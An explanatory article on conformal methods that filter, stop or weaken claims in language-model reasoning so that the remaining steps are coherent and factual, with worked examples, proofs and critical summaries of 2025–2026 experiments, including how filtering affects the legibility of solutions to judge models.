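Arrows from false claims are useful. Suppose the solution also used claim 7 to conclude, correctly, that q is negative. With an arrow from claim 7 to that conclusion, the filter couldn't delete the claim and keep the conclusion. Rubin-Toles and colleagues call this property "dependency". Their theorem doesn't require it, but they find it improves the outputs.

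### What makes an approximate graph good enough?

Rubin-Toles and colleagues set two conditions for an approximate graph, both concerning ancestor-connected sets. A set of claims is ancestor-connected if it includes all the ancestors of its members. Claims 1, 5 and 6 form such a set, but claims 1, 3 and 4 don't, because claim 2 is missing.

- If the claims in an ancestor-connected set have at least one coherently factual order, every topological order of the set must be coherently factual.
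- If an ancestor-connected set has no coherently factual order, no larger set that contains it may have one.

The first condition means the arrows capture enough of the support. Without an arrow from claim 2 to claim 3, for example, the order 1, 3, 2 would respect all the arrows even though claim 3 depends on claim 2. The second condition means adding more claims can't repair a set that has failed. A graph that meets both conditions always exists, because removing the starting point from an ideal graph produces one.

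Extra arrows are allowed, but they can make the filter delete more than it needs to. For example, a graph that links each claim to the next, from claim 1 to claim 8, meets both conditions for this solution, but it makes claims 5 and 6 rely on claims 2, 3 and 4. If the filter deletes claim 2, it must also delete claims 3 to 8, including the sound work on q.

### Building the candidate outputs

The filter next makes a list of possible outputs, or candidates. It starts with the empty set and then uses each claim's risk as a threshold, from lowest to highest. At each threshold it:

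1. Keeps the claims whose risk is at or below the threshold.
2. Goes through those claims in topological order and removes any that lack an ancestor.
3. Records the remaining set together with the threshold.

*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) illustrates the ancestor rule with the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. If the filter deletes the equation p² = 2q², it must also delete the statement that p² is even.

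For the worked example, the procedure gives these candidates:

| Threshold | Claims kept by risk alone | Claims kept after the ancestor rule | Coherently factual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below every risk | None | None | Yes |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 1, 5, 6 | 1, 5, 6 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 5, 6 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 5, 6 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 | No |
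| 0.80 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 | No |

At a threshold of 0.20, the ancestor rule removes claim 3 because claim 2 is missing, and then claim 4 because claim 3 is missing. The result is shorter than the independent filter's output but has no gap. It gives the slope and an equation for q, which the reader can solve. When the threshold reaches 0.50, claim 2 is included, so claims 3 and 4 are too.

Each candidate contains all the claims in the previous one plus at least one more, so eight claims give at most nine candidates. The filter therefore doesn't have to examine all 256 possible subsets.

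### Calibrating the filter

For each calibration case, people judge which candidates are coherently factual. The program then finds r, the risk at which the first candidate fails. In the worked example r = 0.60, where claim 7 enters. If no candidate fails, r is infinite. In the notation of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, where U is a candidate and τ is its threshold:

r = sup{ρ : every candidate (U, τ) with τ ≤ ρ is coherently factual}

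"Sup" stands for supremum, the upper limit of the values that meet the condition. Here every value below 0.60 meets the condition, but 0.60 itself doesn't.

A high r means that a loose filter is enough for that case. Conformal prediction needs a score that is high for cases that need a strict filter, so the program uses 1 − r. It sets q to the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest of the n values of 1 − r. For a new trace, it outputs the candidate with the largest threshold below 1 − q.

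Suppose the values of 1 − r for nine other problems are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.70. With α = 0.2, q is the eighth smallest, 0.45, and 1 − q is 0.55. The largest threshold below 0.55 in the worked example is 0.50, so the filter outputs claims 1 to 6. This is the best possible result, and the filter reached it without labels for this solution.

With different calibration cases, the eighth smallest score might be 0.75. The cut-off would then be 0.25, and the filter would output only claims 1, 5 and 6. The table also includes a very low and a very high value of q.

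| q | 1 − q | Largest threshold below 1 − q | Output | Coherently factual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Claims 1 to 7 | No |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Claims 1 to 6 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Claims 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | None | Nothing | Yes |

When q is 0.30, the filter is too loose for this solution and keeps the wrong value of q in claim 7. The user's choice of α limits how often such failures happen on average.

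Rubin-Toles and colleagues also considered a simpler approach, which they call post-hoc filtering. It runs the independent filter first and then removes any claim whose ancestors are not all present. No claim is left without its support, but the threshold is set without taking the graph into account. Suppose that claim 8 had a risk of only 0.15. The independent filter would need a threshold below 0.15 to exclude it. With the ancestor rule, claim 8 couldn't be included until claim 7 was, at 0.60, so a much looser threshold would still exclude it. Post-hoc filtering uses the stricter threshold, so it may delete more claims than the user's error rate requires.

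### Using later claims to adjust the risks

So far, each claim's risk has come only from the resampled answers. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried an adjustment called descendant weighting, which takes account of the claims that rely on it. The adjusted risk of a claim v is:

σ(v) = (1 − β) × (risk of v) + β × (median risk of the descendants of v)

The descendants of a claim are the claims that rely on it, directly or through other claims. The parameter β ranges from 0, where only the claim's own risk counts, to 1, where only its descendants' risks count. The idea is to trust a claim more if its descendants have high confidence, and less if they are doubtful.

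Setting β = 0.5 changes the risks in the worked example, but claim 8 keeps its own risk because it has no descendants.

| Claim | Original risk | Median risk of descendants | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.475 | 0.3375 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
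| 8 | 0.80 | None | 0.80 |

Claim 2 benefits most. Its descendants are claims 3, 4 and 8, with risks of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.80, so their median is 0.20 and claim 2's risk falls from 0.50 to 0.35. It is now included at almost the same threshold as claim 3, which depends on it. A threshold of 0.45 would keep claims 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 instead of only 1, 5 and 6.

The same rule raises the risk of claim 4 from 0.15 to 0.475 because the claim's only descendant is the wrong total in claim 8, although the error came from claim 7. Even so, the adjustment separates true claims from false ones more clearly. The highest risk of a true claim is now 0.475 and the lowest risk of a false one is 0.70, compared with 0.50 and 0.60 before.

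These outputs aren't a fair comparison of the two scoring methods, because changing the method also changes the calibration scores and therefore q. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried values of β from 0 to 1 and chose 0.5 because it performed well. They found that the results were less sensitive to small changes in β with the median than with the alternatives they tested, and suggest this is because the median ignores outliers. β should be tuned on problems separate from those used for calibration, since the guarantee assumes that the scoring method was fixed before calibration.

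### The theorem and its proof

Rubin-Toles and colleagues prove two bounds on how often the method succeeds. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, then:

P(the output is coherently factual) ≥ 1 − α

If, in addition, every graph meets the two conditions for an approximate deducibility graph and every unfiltered response contains an error, then:

P(the output is coherently factual) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

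With α = 0.2, the probability is between 80% and 90% for nine calibration cases, and between 80% and 81% for 99. The upper bound matters because a filter that succeeds much more often than the user asked has probably deleted claims it could have kept.

The proof starts with the ranking argument. The new case has its own r, which is unknown because nobody has labelled the case. Exchangeability still implies that 1 − r is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. If no scores are tied, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Mohri and Hashimoto break ties by adding a little random noise.

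For the lower bound, suppose that 1 − r is at most q, so r is at least 1 − q. The output's threshold is below 1 − q, so it is also below r. By the definition of r, every candidate with a threshold below r is coherently factual, so the output is too. In the worked example with q = 0.45, r is 0.60 and the output's threshold is 0.50.

The upper bound requires showing that the output fails whenever 1 − r is greater than q, or equivalently, whenever r is below 1 − q. Since every response contains an error, r is finite, and a candidate fails at that threshold. The output has the largest threshold below 1 − q, so it either is the failed candidate or contains it. By the second condition on the graph, adding claims cannot repair the failure, so the output fails as well. With q = 0.30, for example, the cut-off is 0.70, so the output includes the false claim that entered at 0.60.

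*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) reuses this proof for a filter on scientific text.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The lower bound holds even if the graphs are bad. Suppose GPT-4o leaves out the arrow from claim 2 to claim 3. At a threshold of 0.20, the graph rule would keep claims 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with the same gap as before. If this were a calibration case, a person judging the candidate would reject it, and r would fall from 0.60 to 0.20. Enough cases like this would raise q and make the filter stricter, which would preserve the bound but remove more true claims.

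This reasoning depends on someone judging each candidate directly. Rubin-Toles and colleagues call these judgements gold standard labels. They also used silver standard labels, which take less work. For these, annotators judge each claim once, assuming its ancestors in the graph are true, and a program then accepts any ancestor-connected candidate whose claims have all passed.

Silver labels can hide the effect of a missing arrow. Without the arrow from claim 2, the annotator may still accept claim 3, because the equation is true. The program then accepts the candidate with the gap, r stays at 0.60, and the filter doesn't become stricter. With silver labels, the lower bound is only as reliable as the graphs, even though graph quality doesn't appear in the theorem.

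Gold labels also have a weakness, because people disagree about how much an argument may leave unstated. The guarantee applies to coherent factuality as the annotators understood it. A reader who needs more steps written out than the annotators did might find gaps in more than a fraction α of the outputs.

The upper bound assumes that every response contains an error, which is unrealistic for a strong model. Hittesdorf and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to solve 202 competition problems, and 81.2% of the solutions were entirely correct. If a user of that model accepted an error rate of 30%, calibration would usually leave every solution unfiltered. About 81% of the outputs would then be coherently factual, well above the 70% or so that the upper bound allows. Exceeding the bound does no harm here, since the user gets complete solutions and a lower error rate than they were willing to accept.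 Rubin-Toles and colleagues say that the bound still holds approximately when the share of responses with errors is greater than the accepted error rate, α.

### What the guarantee doesn't promise

A success rate of 80% is an average over many questions, so the chance that a particular output is sound may be higher or lower. If two thirds of the problems were easy, the filter could succeed on 95% of the easy ones and only 50% of the hard ones and still have an overall rate of 80%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns of this pattern and notes that an exact guarantee for each prompt is impossible without strong assumptions.

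The average also covers different possible calibration sets. The theorem by Rubin-Toles and colleagues is worded for a fixed set, but its proof takes the probability over both the choice of that set and the new case. A user normally calibrates once and keeps the result, so an unlucky set can affect every later output.

With only nine cases, this variation is large. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, the chance that a new score is at most q averages 80% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The chance is below 70% for roughly one calibration set in five. With 99 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 4 points. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) also notes that the stability of the achieved rate depends on the size of the calibration set.

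The filter doesn't guarantee a final answer either, because it can only delete claims. It can't replace −16.5 with −21.5, so the best output for the worked example stops at claim 6, with p = 8 and an unsolved equation for q. A reader who wants p + q still has to solve for q and add it to p.

Finally, the output may be empty. An empty list contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as coherently factual. A useless filter could therefore meet the 80% target by deleting every claim in a random 80% of cases and leaving the rest alone. The method described here isn't designed to do this, but it can still delete a whole response, as it does in the worked example when q is 0.97. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method left a substantial share of responses with no claims on one dataset.

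Better risk scores can reduce the number of empty outputs, but only to a limited extent. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that if a model's underlying error rate is far above the target, any method that makes no assumptions about the data's distribution must withhold a large share of outputs.

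## How well does coherence-preserving filtering work?

Researchers measure the success rate, which is how often the filtered output is coherently factual. They also measure claim retention, the share of the original claims that remains, because a filter can meet its guarantee by deleting too much.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues filtered GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems and kept close to 80% of the claims at a 90% success rate. But when Hittesdorf and colleagues applied the same method to solutions by the newer GPT-5-mini, it kept fewer than half the claims at about the same success rate.

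### Results on MATH and FELM

Rubin-Toles and colleagues took their MATH problems and GPT-4 solutions from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments. They used GPT-4o to generate the deducibility graphs and 50 labelled cases to set the threshold. They also tested the method on word problems from FELM.

Filtering raised the share of GPT-4's solutions without errors from about 72% to 85% while keeping nearly 90% of the claims, or to 90% while keeping close to 80%. With descendant weighting, the filter kept at least 40% of the claims even at the strictest targets.

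The evidence is stronger for MATH than for FELM because the MATH solutions have both gold labels and silver labels, which assume that the graph is right. For a solution with eight claims, silver labels take eight judgements, while gold labels could take up to 256, one for each subset of the claims.

On MATH, Rubin-Toles and colleagues set the threshold with silver labels and checked the outputs against gold ones. The success rates stayed within both theoretical bounds, so the silver labels, which are easier to obtain, worked well there. FELM had only silver labels, and its success rates missed the target slightly. Rubin-Toles and colleagues suggest that incorrect graphs or the lack of gold labels could explain this.

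Mohri and Hashimoto's independent filter met its targets under its own claim-by-claim standard but missed them under the stricter standard of coherent factuality, including at every value of α on FELM. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026 while testing their method, Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning. With a target of 90%, a claim-by-claim filter succeeded on 62.4% of MATH problems, 70.0% of GSM8K problems and 87.0% of world-knowledge questions. Raising the target to 95% lowered its success rate on MATH to 54.8%, possibly because the extra deletions left more claims without support.

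Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried two simpler ways to use a graph. One replaced GPT-4o's graph with a chain in which each claim relies on the one before it. For most values of α, this kept fewer claims on MATH than the full method did. It did better on FELM, where each step in a solution is probably more likely to build on the step just before it.

The other, post-hoc filtering, often exceeded the success rate the user had asked for, but deleted extra claims to do so. At the same achieved success rate, it kept about as many claims as the full method, but it would keep fewer if the user chose the same α for both.

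In two problems, the independent filter deleted steps that the remaining steps depended on. One problem was to find the annual interest rate on an investment that grows from $1,000 to $1,225 in three years. The independent filter deleted the compound-interest formula but kept the claims that explain its symbols and substitute numbers into it. The coherent filter kept the formula. In the other problem, the ratio of men to women on a bus is 5:9. The independent filter deleted the sum 5 + 9 = 14, which left the 14 in a later division unexplained.

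With α = 0.1, 64% of the error-free outputs from each filter contained the correct final answer. Preserving coherence therefore didn't reduce this share, but more than a third still lacked the answer. For example, one problem was to find the smallest x at which √((x − 3)² − (x − 8)²) is a real number. The independent filter kept the answer, 11/2, but deleted the inequality that leads to it, (2x − 11)(5) ≥ 0, while the coherent filter did the opposite.

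### Asking the model to finish a filtered solution

A model can try to restore what the filter removed. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered text back to the model with the original question and asked it to complete the solution. They counted the result as correct only if all the new claims and reasoning were correct.

| α | Errors before filtering | Errors after completing coherent text | Errors after completing independently filtered text |
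|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 28% | 10.88% | 16.56% |
| 0.15 | 28% | 14% | 18.84% |

Coherent text helped more than independently filtered text at every setting. Rubin-Toles and colleagues suggest that the model can parse it and build on it more easily. The difference was largest at α = 0.05, where the independently filtered text barely helped. A strict independent filter deletes many claims without regard to what depends on them, so the model may have had little usable reasoning to continue from.

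The experiment didn't include a second attempt without any filtered text, so some of the improvement might have come from trying again. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover the new steps. With α = 0.05, the filtered text should contain an error at most 5% of the time on average, but 10% of the completed solutions were wrong.

### How accurate are the graphs?

Rubin-Toles and colleagues compared ten of GPT-4o's graphs with ideal graphs they built by hand. The average edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other, was 1.8. All ten of GPT-4o's graphs met the two conditions for an approximate deducibility graph.

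Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did much worse. Its first ten graphs had an average edit distance of 10.7, and only four met the conditions. Some of its graphs contained loops, which Rubin-Toles and colleagues replaced with a simple chain. They still found the graphs useful for filtering. However, they used silver labels both to set the threshold and to check the results, so a missing arrow could go unnoticed at both stages.

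Filtering also kept more claims with GPT-4o's graphs than with the ideal graphs in a comparison on ten MATH problems. Rubin-Toles and colleagues attribute this surprising result to arrows between false claims, which an ideal graph doesn't need, such as the arrow from claim 7 to claim 8 in the worked example. These arrows delay the entry of false claims, so the calibrated threshold can be looser and keep more true claims in other solutions. Half of GPT-4o's graphs that contained false claims had arrows between those claims.

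The approach doesn't suit every kind of text. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops. A person's birthplace doesn't usually follow from their profession, or vice versa, so there is little structure for a graph to record.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024. Hittesdorf and colleagues ran a more recent test on solutions from GPT-5-mini. The solutions averaged 7.3 claims each, and about 81% of them were entirely correct before any filtering.

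With a target of 90%, the original filter had a success rate of 89.7% but kept only 3.33 claims per problem. The user would lose more than half of the text, most of it correct, to raise the success rate by about 8.5 percentage points. With a target of 95%, the filter kept only 1.44 claims. The problems and annotators differed from those in the 2025 study, so the retention figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that using a stronger model doesn't automatically reduce how much text the filter removes.

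Some of the filter's errors occur because its risk score depends on how often the model repeats a claim. For example, one solution used Vieta's formulas, which relate the coefficients of an equation to its solutions. GPT-5-mini rarely chose this method again, so the filter deleted all 12 claims even though they were correct. In another case, the model repeated a false claim many times, so the filter kept the entire faulty solution.

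Coherence-preserving filtering is also harder to apply to long traces. Rubin-Toles and colleagues report that GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for outputs with many claims. An eight-claim solution has 28 pairs of claims that could be linked, while a 200-claim trace has 19,900. Abandoned attempts are another problem because the graph has no separate label for false claims that the model has withdrawn, so annotators would need a rule for handling them.

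### Learning a better risk score

One response is to train the risk score so that the filter keeps as many true claims as possible. Hittesdorf and colleagues presented a method for this, Differentiable Conformal Training, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They call the resulting filter Differentiable Coherent Factuality.

Ordinary training methods work by making small changes to a model and measuring whether the result improves. The original filter makes this difficult because it either keeps a claim or deletes it. Lowering the risk of claim 2 from 0.50 to 0.45, for example, has no effect on the output when the threshold is 0.20. During training, Hittesdorf and colleagues therefore replace each yes-or-no decision with a number between 0 and 1:

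p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(threshold − risk) / T))

T controls how sharply p changes near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.20 and T = 0.05, claims 1, 2 and 3 of the worked example get values of about 0.95, 0.002 and 0.50.

The program then applies a gradual version of the ancestor rule by taking a weighted geometric mean of the values for a claim and its ancestors. With equal weights, the value for claim 3 is the cube root of 0.95 × 0.0025 × 0.50, or about 0.11. On its own, claim 3 would have a value of 0.50, but the mean is much lower because claim 2 is almost certainly missing. If training slightly lowers the risk of claim 2, the value for claim 3 also rises slightly, so the program can measure the improvement.

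Similar approximations replace the remaining steps, including the search for the first failing candidate and the choice of threshold from the calibration cases. In each round of training, the program sets a threshold on one part of the training data, filters another part, and adjusts the risk score to keep more true claims. Hittesdorf and colleagues prove that the smooth version approaches the original filter as the approximations become sharper. In their tests, the two versions made the same decision on 90% to 100% of individual claims.

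After training, the original filter uses the learned score to make its yes-or-no decisions. The guarantee still requires calibration cases not used in training, but Hittesdorf and colleagues don't specify which cases set the final threshold.

The table shows their results on MATH.

| Target success rate | Original score: success rate | Original score: claims kept | Learned score: success rate | Learned score: claims kept |
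|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97.09% | 0.73 | 96.55% | 1.76 |
| 95% | 94.85% | 1.44 | 95.55% | 2.31 |
| 94% | 94.10% | 1.74 | 94.14% | 3.56 |
| 92% | 91.82% | 2.31 | 94.14% | 3.69 |
| 90% | 89.68% | 3.33 | 89.64% | 5.99 |

At the 90% target, the learned score keeps about 82% of the claims instead of 46%, which is a substantial improvement. The paper's most prominent figure, a gain of 141%, comes from the first row, where it amounts to about one extra claim per problem and the learned score narrowly missed its target. At targets of 98% and 99%, the filter deleted everything.

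The gains were smaller on FELM. At a requested success rate of 90%, the learned score kept 71.2% of the claims, compared with 68.9% for the original. At 92%, it kept 52.7%, compared with 61.3% for the original, although its success rate was higher than requested. FELM's solutions are shorter, and repetition is a better sign of correctness there.

The learned score is a weighted sum of about 30 features of each claim. On MATH, the most influential features were how well connected the claim was in the graph and how late it came in the solution, followed by how often the model repeated it. The learned score helped with the solution that used Vieta's formulas, keeping nine of the 12 claims. It also correctly rejected the faulty solution that the original filter had kept.

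But connections and position don't show whether a claim is true. With a target of 91%, the learned score was slightly higher on average for false claims than for true ones, yet the filter kept about twice as many claims as before. This is possible because calibration depends mainly on which claims fall near the threshold. Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the learned score may work less well on reasoning that is well structured but wrong. The eight-claim solution is an example because its false claims fit neatly into the graph.

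Learning a score also doesn't help unless the training accounts for the whole filter. Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a standard classifier, XGBoost, on the same features to predict which claims were correct. When they used its predictions as risk scores, the filter kept almost nothing at strict targets.

### Stopping before the first error

Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning, also presented at ICML in 2026, acts while the model is still writing. Wang and colleagues designed it to decide when a model should continue and when it should stop and rethink. After each new step, the program scores all the claims so far as a group. For a set of claims U, the score is:

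S(U) = B(U) + λ × (number of claims in U)

B(U) is a trained network's estimate of the risk of the whole set, and λ is a small penalty for each additional claim. The program continues until S exceeds a calibrated threshold, then returns the last set that did not exceed it.

Suppose λ is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.70. If B is 0.20 for claims 1 to 6 of the worked example, their score is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, so the program continues. If adding claim 7 raises B to 0.55, the score becomes 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90, and the program stops and returns claims 1 to 6.

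The penalty prevents the score from falling back below the threshold. A network might lower its estimate of B from 0.30 to 0.27 after processing another claim, but the penalty of 0.05 would still make the total rise. Wang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ always keeps the total from falling. They can't calculate the smallest safe value exactly, so they estimate it from the calibration cases.

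To set the threshold, the program records the score at which the first false claim enters in each calibration case. It then chooses a threshold low enough to stop before the first false claim in at least 1 − α of new cases, on average. As with the original filter, a poor risk estimate makes the program stop sooner but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

With a target of 90%, the method's success rates were 90.8% on MATH, 92.1% on GSM8K and 89.9% on the world-knowledge questions. It kept 34.8%, 26.9% and 25.3% of the claims, respectively. These shares are lower than the figures from Rubin-Toles and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues didn't run the 2025 filter in this comparison.

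Stopping at the first error can lose more correct work than deletion does. If a solver worked on q before p, the wrong value in claim 7 would come before the correct work on p in claims 2, 3 and 4. A filter that sees the complete solution could delete claim 7 and keep those three claims, but a program that stops at claim 7 would never reach them.

Wang and colleagues also offer a looser "no-miss" target, which is meant to keep every true claim even if some false ones remain. This avoids very short outputs, but at α = 0.1 it left an average of about half a false claim per solution.

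They then tested whether stopping and rethinking leads to better answers by comparing their method with the 2025 filter on three models. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, their method corrected 43.2% of the wrong answers and changed 16.3% of the right ones to wrong ones. The 2025 filter corrected 12.3% of the wrong answers and changed 70.4% of the right ones to wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy improvement of 18.77%. This figure is the percentage of wrong answers corrected minus the percentage of right answers spoiled, averaged over six tests. The two percentages are taken from different groups of answers, so the difference between them isn't a gain in accuracy. But the numbers of right and wrong answers can be worked out from the percentages. For Llama on GSM8K, the percentages match 257 right answers and 243 wrong ones out of 500. The accuracies below are calculated this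 way.

| Model and benchmark | Original answers | After the 2025 filter | After Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 51.4% | 21.2% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GSM8K | 46% | 46% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 66% | 20% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 52% | 16% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, MATH | 18% | 14% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 76% | 40% | 78% |

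Accuracy rose in five of the six tests but fell by 10 points for the DeepSeek model on GSM8K. The 18.77% average nevertheless includes a positive value for that test. The GSM8K tests of the Qwen and DeepSeek models each used only 50 questions.

Some of the starting accuracies are also suspiciously low. For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B to solve 76.0% of school arithmetic problems. Wang and colleagues say their reference answers came from "randomized rethinking", so these may not always have been the benchmarks' own answers.

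The poor results for the 2025 filter seem to conflict with the earlier re-prompting experiment, in which coherent text reduced errors from 28% to as little as 10%. Perhaps GPT-4 could fill the gaps in a shortened solution but these small models couldn't. The two experiments also used different prompts and targets, so they don't isolate the cause.

### Weakening a claim instead of deleting it

A third approach replaces a doubtful claim with a less specific one. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, developed it for factual questions. Their method works as follows:

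1. A language model answers the same question 100 times, and another model groups answers that mean the same thing.
2. Starting with the most common answer, the method adds groups with similar meanings to form larger and larger sets.
3. A language model writes a claim that covers each set but excludes the remaining answers.
4. Calibration chooses how large the set must be to meet the target error rate.

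In one example, the question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The first answer, Kyiv, was wrong, and so was a vaguer one, a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine. The vaguest, a major cultural centre of Ukraine, was correct.

The last step uses Learn-Then-Test, which treats each level of vagueness as a separate hypothesis. It accepts a level only if the calibration data provide strong evidence that its error rate is low enough. Ordinary conformal prediction would require each vaguer claim to cover everything the previous one did, but a language model's claims don't always do this.

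Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions on which GPT-4o was 38.2% accurate. With the method, Llama-3-8B exceeded GPT-4o's score by giving less specific answers. A separate measure of informativeness fell steadily as the answers became vaguer. They also trained a model to rewrite individual claims from biographies, and more of the claims were factually correct after rewriting. They didn't test the method on chains of reasoning.

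In the worked example, deletion leaves claims 1 to 6, which support each other but don't answer the question. Regeneration could complete the argument by replacing claim 7 with q = −21.5 and claim 8 with p + q = −13.5, but someone would have to check the new steps. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* describes a system that checks each regenerated step. However, the paper's definitions closely repeat those of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, and it gives two different scores for GPT-4 on the same benchmark, so its results need independent confirmation.

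Rewriting could change claim 7 to "q is between −25 and −15", which is true and follows from the equation in claim 6. But claim 8 could then be no more precise than "p + q is between −17 and −7", and every other claim that relies on claim 7 would lose precision too.

Weakening an early claim could also create a gap. If claim 1 were weakened to "the slope is negative", claim 3 would no longer have a source for the value −3/2. The ancestor rule wouldn't detect this, because claim 1 would still be present. To preserve coherence, a method for rewriting arguments would have to check whether each revised claim still supports the later claims that depend on it.

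## Is coherent reasoning easier to check?

Coherent reasoning seems easier for other language models to check. When a solution includes the steps that later steps depend on, a model checking it is less likely to reject sound work and may also miss fewer errors. But a solution that an expert finds coherent can still skip steps that a weaker reader needs. Few studies have changed a solution's coherence while holding everything else constant.

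These studies usually measure legibility, which is how easily a person or another model can follow and check a trace. Legibility matters most when the checker couldn't have solved the problem alone, because the checker must then rely mostly on the written steps.

### How researchers measure legibility

A checker's accuracy is the most direct measure of how easy reasoning is to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge correct and incorrect solutions, and recorded their accuracy and the time they took. The researchers also used small language models as checkers.

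Other researchers ask people or AI judges to rate the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) describes several earlier studies of this kind. Emmons and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to estimate whether a person could read and follow a trace. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, used one to look for meaningless text. Bhambri and colleagues (2025) asked people whether traces were interpretable. Ratings are easy to collect, but a reader can find a solution clear and still miss a mistake in it.

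Roytburg and colleagues test whether a weaker model can use part of a trace to reach the right answer. They also measure the trace's length and count its repetitions and the steps where the model changes direction. These measures can mislead on their own, because a trace consisting only of "the answer is 5" is short and has no repetitions or changes of direction, but contains no reasoning.

### Why coherence should help, and when it may not be enough

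A checker can test a coherent solution one step at a time. One solution that Rubin-Toles and colleagues filtered calculates the total cost of John's physical therapy, which he attends twice a week for six weeks, for two hours at a time, at $125 an hour. The claim-by-claim filter kept the number of sessions (6 × 2 = 12) and the total (250 × 12 = 3,000), but deleted the cost of one session (2 × 125 = 250), so the reader has to work out where the 250 came from. The coherent filter kept that step, so the reader only has to check three multiplications.

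A checker who finds a gap in the reasoning can try to fill it, which takes time and skill. If that fails, the checker must either accept the next step and risk missing an error, or reject it and risk a false alarm. Gaps can also make mistakes harder to find. In the eight-claim solution about points on a line, claim 6 states an equation and claim 7 gives the wrong solution to it, so a reader can find the mistake by solving the equation. Without claim 6, the reader would have to set up the equation first.

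How much coherence helps with checking depends on the reader, because a step that is obvious to one person or model may be a gap to another. Roytburg and colleagues note that a locally coherent trace might skip reasoning that only a strong model can fill in.

Adding more steps doesn't always make reasoning easier to check, because long texts are harder to read. Roytburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that wordy traces make it harder for weak models to oversee stronger ones.

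### A direct test on filtered solutions

Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested whether their coherent filter makes solutions easier to grade than the independent filter does. They showed GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each question with the claims left after filtering, and asked for a yes or no answer on whether those claims contained any errors.

The test used error rates (α) of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. It included only cases in which the two filters gave different, non-empty outputs, and either both outputs contained a false claim or neither did. The test is unusually relevant because it largely holds factuality constant while changing coherence.

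The table shows the judges' mistakes as a share of all the outputs they graded. A false positive is an output that the judge wrongly said contained an error, and a false negative is one whose error the judge missed.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Judge | False positives, coherent filter | False positives, independent filter | False negatives, coherent filter | False negatives, independent filter |
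|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 17% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-70B | 15% | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | 26% | 36% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | 8% | 11% | 8% | 9% |

(The appendix prints the independent filter's results for the third row under the heading for the fourth, judging by the order of its tables.)

Both kinds of mistake were less common with the coherent filter in all four rows, but most of the improvement came from fewer false positives. When GPT-4o judged GPT-4's solutions, for example, it wrongly flagged about 22% of the sound outputs from the coherent filter and 41% of those from the independent filter.

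The evidence that judges caught more errors is weaker. Only about 11% of the Llama outputs contained a false claim, and Llama missed roughly three quarters of these with either filter. A judge that approved every Llama output would have been right about 89% of the time, more often than either real judge.

The false positives also have two possible explanations. A judge might have been unable to confirm a true claim because its support was missing, which would show that gaps make claims harder to verify. Or it might have reported the gap itself as an error, which is a reasonable response to the question it was asked but would show only that judges treat gaps as errors. Asking separately about false claims and missing steps would help distinguish the two.

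Rubin-Toles and colleagues don't report how many outputs the judges graded, so it is hard to tell whether differences of one or two percentage points are meaningful. They left a study with human readers to future work. The judges were about as capable as the models that wrote the solutions, so the test provides little evidence about how weaker checkers would do.

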